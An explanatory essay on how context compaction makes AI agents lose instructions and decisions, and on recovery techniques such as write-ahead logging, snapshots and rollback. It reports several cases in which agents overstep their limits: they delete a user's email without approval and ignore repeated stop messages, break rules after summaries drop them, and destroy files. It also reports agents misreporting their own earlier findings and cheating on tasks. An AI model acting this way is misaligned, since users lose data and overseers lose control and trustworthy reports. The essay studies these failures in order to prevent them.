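Game theorists say that a player has imperfect recall if it forgets things it once knew or did. In their 1997 paper *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein illustrate this with an absent-minded driver. The road has two identical exits, and at each one the driver can't remember whether it is the first or the second. The payoff is 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second, and 1 for driving past both.

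A driver with a good memory would take the second exit and get 4. The absent-minded driver can't follow that plan, because any rule for the second exit also applies at the first. Always exiting pays 0 and never exiting pays 1. The best plan made in advance is to drive on with probability p at each exit, which gives an average of

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = ⅔, where it equals 4/3.

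After compaction, an agent that reads a limit of 45 may also be unable to tell whether the limit was always 45 or whether the agent itself changed it from 30. Its remaining text is the same in both cases, so it has to act the same way in both, even though it could tell them apart before compaction.

Compaction can therefore raise the agent's uncertainty about the original value, X. If h is the full history and c(h) the summary, then

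H(X | c(h)) ≥ H(X | h),

and the difference is the number of bits about X that the agent has lost from its own memory. A log may still supply them, as may the earlier text if the surrounding program saved it.

### How much summaries lose

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, gave a model 2,000 exact facts about drugs and had it summarize them in about 3,000 characters. The model then answered 40% of questions about the facts correctly and responded to the other 60% that it didn't have the information. Fewer than 40% of the 2,000 facts probably survived, since 800 facts would have had to fit into fewer than four characters each. The questions may have been disproportionately about facts that happened to be in the summary.

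A second experiment by Zahn and Chana is closer to the service example. They placed 20 unusual project requirements in a long conversation, such as a retry limit of 7 instead of the default 3. After one round of compaction, 91% of the requirements remained, then 62% after two rounds and 46% after three. A constant retention rate of 91% per round would have left about 75% after three. The model went on working with no sign that anything was missing, and broke requirements it had lost. It had reported gaps when asked for a missing fact, but in this experiment no one asked it about requirements such as the retry limit.

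Zahn and Chana use these results to promote a database for storing facts outside the model. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), which also promotes an alternative to compaction, reports similar losses. After three rounds, agents retained 62.0% of general knowledge from earlier conversations, 36.3% of corrections to how they should work, and 31.5% of facts about particular events. The paper lists configuration values among the details summarizers drop when space is short.

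Losing this much information doesn't always lower an agent's score on a long task. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens on three sets of long research and programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each performed about the same at every threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, scored 0.38 on one set at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

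Salle and colleagues attribute the steady scores partly to the tasks themselves. The goal never changes and the agent's work stays on disk, so the agent can recover most of what it needs by reading its own files. It can't recover rules this way. One set of tasks came with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of them and the tenth about two, although the prompt explicitly asked for constraints to be kept. Later summaries work from earlier ones, so once a rule has dropped out, nothing brings it back. (Losing the rules doesn't explain when agents began to cheat in these tests, because the cheating started before the first compaction.)

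In 44 real coding sessions, compaction dropped 19% of users' instructions overall. It dropped only 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. A half-built feature can remind the agent what the user wanted, but an instruction not to touch a file leaves no trace in the code because following it changes nothing.

### Losing a decision

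An agent can also lose its reasons for a plan and then conclude that the plan was impossible. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied one session in which this happened. A user wanted an add-on for a terminal program so that text selected with the mouse would copy without stray spaces and line breaks. The agent, Qwen3.8-27B, worked out that it could intercept the program's own copy function. Compaction occurred before it had written any code, and afterward the agent built a workaround and told the user that the copy function couldn't be intercepted.

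Woolford and Suzuki repeatedly replayed the session from just before the compaction. With the full text, the agent carried out its earlier plan in all 15 runs. With the program's standard summary, it did so in only 13 of 35. The summarizer's input excluded the private reasoning in which the agent had made its decision, and 26 of the 35 summaries stated flatly that the approach was impossible. Some agents then treated this as their own finding. One wrote "I confirmed earlier" about a claim that came from the summary.

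The agent kept to its plan more often when compaction preserved more of its own words. Woolford had designed another compaction method that keeps all the visible text the agent wrote, and the agent kept to its plan in 24 of 35 runs with it. On a newer model, GPT-6.1 Terra, the agent kept to its plan in 14 of 20 runs with a version of this method that had no access to the earlier reasoning, and in none with the standard summary. These figures all come from a single session, so they don't show how often compaction reverses a decision. In this case the agent could still find the answer again in the program's code, and in some runs it did.

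Woolford and Suzuki also describe Compact-Bench, a test by Sun and colleagues in which an agent continues a half-finished repair from either the full history or only a summary. The summaries could keep the file to repair and the relevant code but omit the progress needed to finish. The agent may then have to repeat experiments that already failed, which wastes nothing but time if each attempt leaves the system unchanged.

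### Losing an instruction to wait

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had started deleting her email without permission (quoted in Willison, 2026). She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. "During the compaction," she said, "it lost my original instruction."

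According to Willison's description of Yue's screenshots, one of the agent's commands was meant to trash everything in the inbox from before February 15 that wasn't on a keep list. Yue messaged the agent three times in about three minutes to tell it to stop, but it continued, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

Reports differ on how much email Yue lost. Goldman (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) refers only to an attempt to delete emails. The commands were for Gmail, which normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so she may have been able to recover some of them.

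The cause is also uncertain because the explanation comes from Yue, not a published record of the compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had removed instructions for the agent to be proactive and might have missed one. Losing the original instruction would also not explain why the agent carried on after receiving three new messages to stop.

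Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether compaction could have this effect. They gave an agent a similar inbox and the same kind of instruction, compacted its text at 100,000 tokens, and then sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorize any deletions. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted email without approval afterward.

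The instruction remained in only 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted email in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent deleted email in 13 sessions instead of 30. Some deletions still occurred, perhaps because some summaries had already changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

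In a larger set of tests, Wang and colleagues found that the summarizers kept only 17% of users' restrictions on average, compared with 81% of instructions in the real coding sessions. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller models and added each restriction to a long conversation that often had little to do with it. Restrictions were usually more likely to survive if they came near the end of the conversation or if the conversation was shorter. An instruction given once at the start of a long task is therefore especially likely to be lost.

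Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether the missing rule causes the violation. Seven models received rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break the rule. They never carried out the request while the rule was in the full text, but did so in 30% of cases after the text was compacted into a summary. With one model, GLM-5.1, Chen also edited the summary directly. The model broke the rules in 60% of runs when the summary omitted them and in none when Chen put them back. It also broke none when given a long, uncompacted text, so length alone wasn't responsible.

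Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek-V4's. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the difference is large. A model that appears to follow rules reliably may do so only because its own summaries usually include them.

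## Keeping the evidence needed for repair

A lost rule, photograph or setting can be restored only if a copy of it survives the change. The simplest precaution is for the agent to read the service's setting before writing 45, so that the old value is in its memory. This takes little effort and is enough for a short task, but the number can be lost in a crash or a compaction, and it can also be out of date. *Atomix* (2026), which describes a transaction system for agents' tool calls, points out that locking each call separately leaves a gap between reading, planning and writing, so agents with stale plans overwrite each other's work. If someone changes the setting from 30 to 60 just after the agent reads it, and the agent then writes 45, it will later "restore" 30 instead of 60. A compare-and-swap prevents this, because "change 30 to 45" fails unless the value is still 30.

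A before-image is a copy of a value made before the value changes, normally kept in storage. For the service, it could be one line in a file, recording the service's name, the setting, the value 30 and the time. The line survives compaction and restarts only if the agent finishes saving it before the write begins. Database designers have worked out exactly what "before" must mean on a machine that can fail at any moment.

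### Write-ahead logging

*ARIES* (Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, 1992) describes a recovery method built on write-ahead logging. A database stores its data in blocks called pages, which it changes in memory first and copies to disk later. Under the write-ahead rule, the log on disk must contain the information needed to undo a change before the changed page replaces the old one on disk.

Suppose such a database stores the service's limit, and transaction T changes it from 30 to 45:

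1. The database adds record 101 to its log: "T, page 7, limit, before 30, after 45". The record is still only in memory.
2. It changes the limit to 45 in the memory copy of page 7 and marks the page with the number 101.
3. It writes record 101 to disk.
4. It writes page 7 to disk, replacing the 30 there with 45.
5. The power fails before T commits, meaning before it finishes successfully.

After the restart, the database reads its log. Page 7 carries the number 101, so the change had reached the disk. The log has no commit record for T, so the database must undo the change. It logs this repair as record 102, sets the limit back to 30, and marks the page with the new number. Record 102 is a compensation record, which the database may repeat but never undoes. If the power fails again during a long repair, these records show how far the repair got.

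The outcome depends on when the power fails:

| Moment of failure | Limit on disk | Log on disk | Limit after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between steps 3 and 4 | 30 | Before 30, after 45 | 30 |
| Between step 4 and the commit | 45 | Before 30, after 45 | 30 |
| After the commit | 30 or 45 | The same, plus the commit | 45 |
| Between steps 3 and 4, done in the wrong order | 45 | Nothing | 45, with no record of the 30 |

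In the last row, the database has made a blind write.

A database's automatic undo gives an agent limited protection because it covers only unfinished transactions. An agent's write usually commits at once, while its test may run for hours, so the agent needs its own before-image, a copy of the data as it was before the write. Logs can also be lost along with the data they protect. Mohan and colleagues note that systems generally keep two identical copies of the log on different devices.

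A log may record an operation, such as "add 15", instead of the old and new values. This helps when other people change the same number. If an agent adds 15 to a limit of 30 and an administrator then adds 10, the limit is 55. Subtracting 15 leaves 40 and keeps the administrator's change, whereas restoring the old value of 30 would erase it. If the operation was "write 45" instead, the agent can't undo it by subtracting, so it should ask before restoring a setting that someone else has since changed.

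### Snapshots and copy-on-write

A before-image protects a value that the agent knows it is about to change, while a snapshot also protects files that the agent didn't expect a command to touch. The simplest snapshot copies everything. The prototype in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) copied a 250-megabyte project folder and rolled back all 20 induced failures. The copying added 1.82 seconds, or about 39%, to a software installation that otherwise took 4.69 seconds.

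Copy-on-write avoids most of this work. The system freezes the existing files and adds an empty layer on top to hold later edits. Removing the layer restores the old files. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) found that one step of a coding agent changed on average about 0.005% of the stored files and 12.2% of the memory of running programs. Their system saves a checkpoint in 10.83 milliseconds, while the agent is waiting for the model, and returns to one in an average of 1.86 milliseconds. Two systems that take snapshots of whole virtual machines took about a second to save each checkpoint.

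DeltaBox saves memory as well as files because a running program may still hold file contents that a rollback has removed from the disk. The agent's working text also has to match the restored files and memory. *Belayer* (2026), a recovery system for agents in training, restores all three from the same moment instead of simply repeating the agent's actions from an uncertain state, where some of them could take effect twice.

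*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the reports that showed whether recovery was possible, 40% involved some permanent loss. Its remedy is YoloFS, a file system that leaves the user's real files unchanged until the user approves the agent's changes. Until then, the agent sees the files as if its changes had already been made. A journal records what each change replaced, including any file that a rename overwrote. With YoloFS, all 883 of the Cursor user's photographs would have survived the faulty loop.

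After every command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 small projects in which a routine command, such as a code formatter, also deleted or overwrote files. Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it in 8. In the other 3, it took the damage for normal behavior, but the user could still reject the changes. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 projects and asked the user first in the other. Reading and writing a large file ran within 2% of normal speed. The protection ends when the user approves the changes, so a user who misses a deletion in the list can still lose the file.

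Git stores a project's history in a folder inside the project, so an agent can delete the history along with everything else. Some file systems, when rolled back to an earlier point, discard everything after it, including the evidence of what went wrong. YoloFS keeps the abandoned steps, so the agent can also reverse a mistaken rollback.

A snapshot does not cover anything outside its boundary. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that sends a bank transfer and is then restored to a checkpoint taken before the transfer. The agent tries again with a new reference number, and the bank accepts a second payment. Likewise, if the service's setting is stored on another machine, rolling back the agent leaves the setting at 45 and may remove the agent's own record of the 30.

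*Cordon* (2026) holds back outside effects until the whole task passes a check. This suits a confirmation email, which nobody can unsend, but not the service, because its setting must be 45 while the test runs. For remote changes like this one, a system called Planarian records a compensating action and carries it out on rollback. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this works only if such an action exists and succeeds.

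### Holding areas, dry runs and checks

Moving a file to a holding area takes it out of use but keeps its contents. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of agents that repairs cloud services. The system replaces file deletions with moves to a backup volume and rejects destructive commands that it can't make recoverable.

Moving files to a holding area can itself destroy data. If an agent moves two files called settings.txt there from different folders, the second may overwrite the first. Each file needs a unique name and a record of where it came from. A holding area on the same disk as the originals frees no space and won't survive the loss of that disk.

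A dry run tests a set of commands without carrying them out. To test a batch of renames, a program needs only a list of the existing names. It takes the renames in order and stops if a new name is already on the list. Otherwise it removes the old name from the list, adds the new one, and continues. If an agent wants to raise every photograph's number by one, the dry run fails when the renames start with the lowest number and passes when they start with the highest. No order works for swapping two names, so one file needs a temporary name first.

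A dry run can still miss a collision if it compares filenames differently from the real system. Many Macs, for instance, treat Photo.jpg and photo.jpg as the same name. Another program may also create a file between the dry run and the real run, so the real commands should refuse to overwrite existing files.

An agent that checks each write afterward can tell which changes took effect if something fails. Agents often send several changes in one block of code, which may stop halfway. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, examined recorded runs in which this happened and estimate that a harmful recovery followed 24.6% of these partial executions. Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated a change that had already taken effect. The others deleted user data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. A rule for detecting repeated calls found only 41%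 of all the harm.

For the service, an agent should check both that the setting now reads 45 and that the before-image still reads 30. The first check would pass even after a blind write.

### Text that the agent can get back

Manus, a general-purpose agent, shortens its context reversibly. Ji (2025) explains in *Context Engineering for AI Agents* that it can drop the contents of a web page if it keeps the address, or the contents of a document if it keeps the file path. Ji reasons that nobody can reliably predict which observation the agent will need ten steps later.

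The address has to point to something that won't change, so the agent should save the service's reply, "30", in a file and keep the path to that file.

The agent also needs a reason to open the file. Manus keeps a to-do list in a file and rewrites it during the task, which puts its goals back at the end of its context. An agent could keep a list of its changes in the same way. An entry might read: "Service A, limit. Was 30, read at 14:02, reply saved in before/limit.txt. Changing to 45 for the test. Restore afterward." The entry includes the time and the saved reply to record that the agent read the original value rather than guessing it.

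The agent should save the entry before it writes 45, for the same reason that a database writes its log first. If the agent stops after saving the entry, it can read the setting when it resumes. A value of 30 means the write didn't happen, and 45 means it did, provided nobody else has changed the setting. The surrounding program can put the list back into the agent's context after every compaction, so that the list remains available even if the summary omits it.

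### Does undo help agents finish their work?

STRATUS saves the earlier state of each resource it changes and undoes changes in reverse order. After each attempted repair, it measures how badly the cloud system is doing, using alerts, broken service guarantees and lost capacity. If the attempt made matters worse, it undoes the whole attempt and can try something else. Chen and colleagues compared three versions on 13 simulated failures, using GPT-4o:

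| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Retries with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying helped little unless the system first removed the effects of the failed attempt. The sample is small and the model is old, but the difference is large. The design assumes that no one else changes the system at the same time and that every undo works exactly. Its measure of damage would also miss the blind write, because a service running at 45 may trigger no alert.

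*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent return to any earlier step, restoring both its project folder and its working text. The agent carries back a note on what it learned from the failed attempt. On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 87.8% of the time with AgentRewind, compared with 62.2% when it could only carry on and 78.0% when it started over with notes from earlier attempts. The researchers built these tasks themselves, and many involve operations that ordinary tools can't undo. On an existing set of 89 command-line tasks, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

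They also started from 50 runs that had already failed. Agents that could rewind rescued 30% of them, and agents that couldn't rescued 8%.

Partial versions of the system did badly. When the system restored the agent's text but not the folder, success fell to 43.9%, well below the rate with no rewinding. The text then described files that no longer existed in that form. Without the note about the failed attempt, success was 51.2%. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a run in which most of the benefit came from the note. The agent had tried to use several missing tools, which left nothing to undo, but after the rollback the note led it to try an approach that didn't need them.

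One task shows how replacing a file differs from restoring it. An agent had to catalog some image files, six of them deliberately malformed, without changing them. It ran the catalog program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the six with valid images. An agent that could only continue from that point made new malformed files. The software correctly rejected them, but their contents didn't match the originals, so the task failed. With AgentRewind, the agent recovered the original files and completed the task.

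In these tests, a checker told the agent that something was wrong, but an agent that doesn't know it has lost anything has no reason to rewind. Evidence from ordinary use is also scarce. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory, found rollback in 27 of 435 works and no measurements of recovery.

### When a copy is worth taking

Let c be the cost of making and keeping a copy, q the probability of needing it, and L the loss it would then prevent. The copy is worth taking if

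c < qL.

Suppose a wrong limit causes a $400 outage of the service. Without a copy, the agent would guess correctly half the time, so L is $200. If the agent loses the value from its memory in one test out of fifty, q is 0.02 and qL is $4. Saving one number costs far less than that, but a $10 backup of the full server would not be worth it for this purpose alone.

The rule also shows how much cheaper snapshots change the decision. Suppose a copy would save an hour of work, and its only cost is the time it takes:

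| Method | Time per copy | Worth taking if the chance of needing it exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a 250-megabyte folder | 1.82 seconds | 1 in 2,000 |
| Virtual-machine snapshot | 1.07 seconds | 1 in 3,400 |
| DeltaBox checkpoint | 0.011 seconds | 1 in 330,000 |

An agent that underestimates q will copy too rarely. Suppose a copy takes one minute, would prevent a loss of 200 minutes, and is needed after 2% of changes. Then qL is 4 minutes, so the agent should copy. If it believes that q is 0.1%, it expects the copy to save only 0.2 minutes and skips it. Over 1,000 changes, it saves 1,000 minutes of copying but can expect to lose 4,000 minutes of work. An agent that overestimates q can waste at most the 1,000 minutes of copying.

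Agents may underestimate q most when the danger is greatest, because they estimate it from the same beliefs that led them to act. By Gupta's account, Gemini believed that the destination folder existed, and if the folder had existed, there would have been little reason to copy the files first. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known.

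This favors automatic copying by the surrounding system. The service's write command could read the old value, save it, confirm the copy, and only then write 45, stopping if any earlier step failed. This would protect the agent even if it saw no risk. The system could also save the inputs needed to undo each call. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes an earlier system for relying on a language model to find both the operation that reverses each call and the inputs it needs, since the model can get either wrong. Saving the inputs at the time of the call avoids the risk that the model will get them wrong.

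Copies are worth less if they can share the fate of the original. If the accident that destroys the original also destroys the copy with probability r, the rule becomes

c < q(1 − r)L.

If the one-minute copy in the example is in the same folder as the original and r is 0.95, its expected benefit falls from 4 minutes to 0.2 minutes, so it is no longer worth making. AgentRewind keeps its snapshots outside the agent's project folder. A backup that the agent has no permission to delete is even safer.

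### Information that has to be erased

Some information must not be recoverable, such as a leaked password or personal data that someone has a right to have deleted. Erasing it should leave as much uncertainty about its value as if the system had never stored it.

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents against this standard. The researchers gave an agent a made-up secret, deleted the original record, and compared the agent with one that had never received the secret. A single question recovered the secret from agents using a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in about two-thirds of cases, and never from the comparison agents. Summaries and other notes derived from the record still contained the secret. Even when no complete copy was left, three families of models rebuilt it from separately stored parts in 62% to 99% of cases.

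Every before-image, snapshot and log is another place where data may need to be erased. One solution is to encrypt each person's data with a separate key, so that destroying the key makes all the encrypted copies unreadable. Restoring a snapshot can also bring back erased data, so the system needs a list of past erasures to repeat after each restoration. The list should identify the erased records without containing their data.

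Leaving secrets out of the copies is simpler, but it can leave out too much. AgentRewind's snapshots skip files named .env, which often contain ordinary settings as well as passwords. If the service's limit were stored in one of these files, a rewind would leave the limit at 45.

One of Zhuang and colleagues' tasks requires an agent to both erase and repair. Someone has committed passwords to a code repository, and some coworkers' unfinished work survives only in commits that no branch points to. Removing the passwords completely means purging all such commits, so starting with the purge would permanently destroy the unfinished work. The agent must first put that work back on a branch and give the passwords to the person who will replace them, then remove the passwords from the whole history and run the purge.
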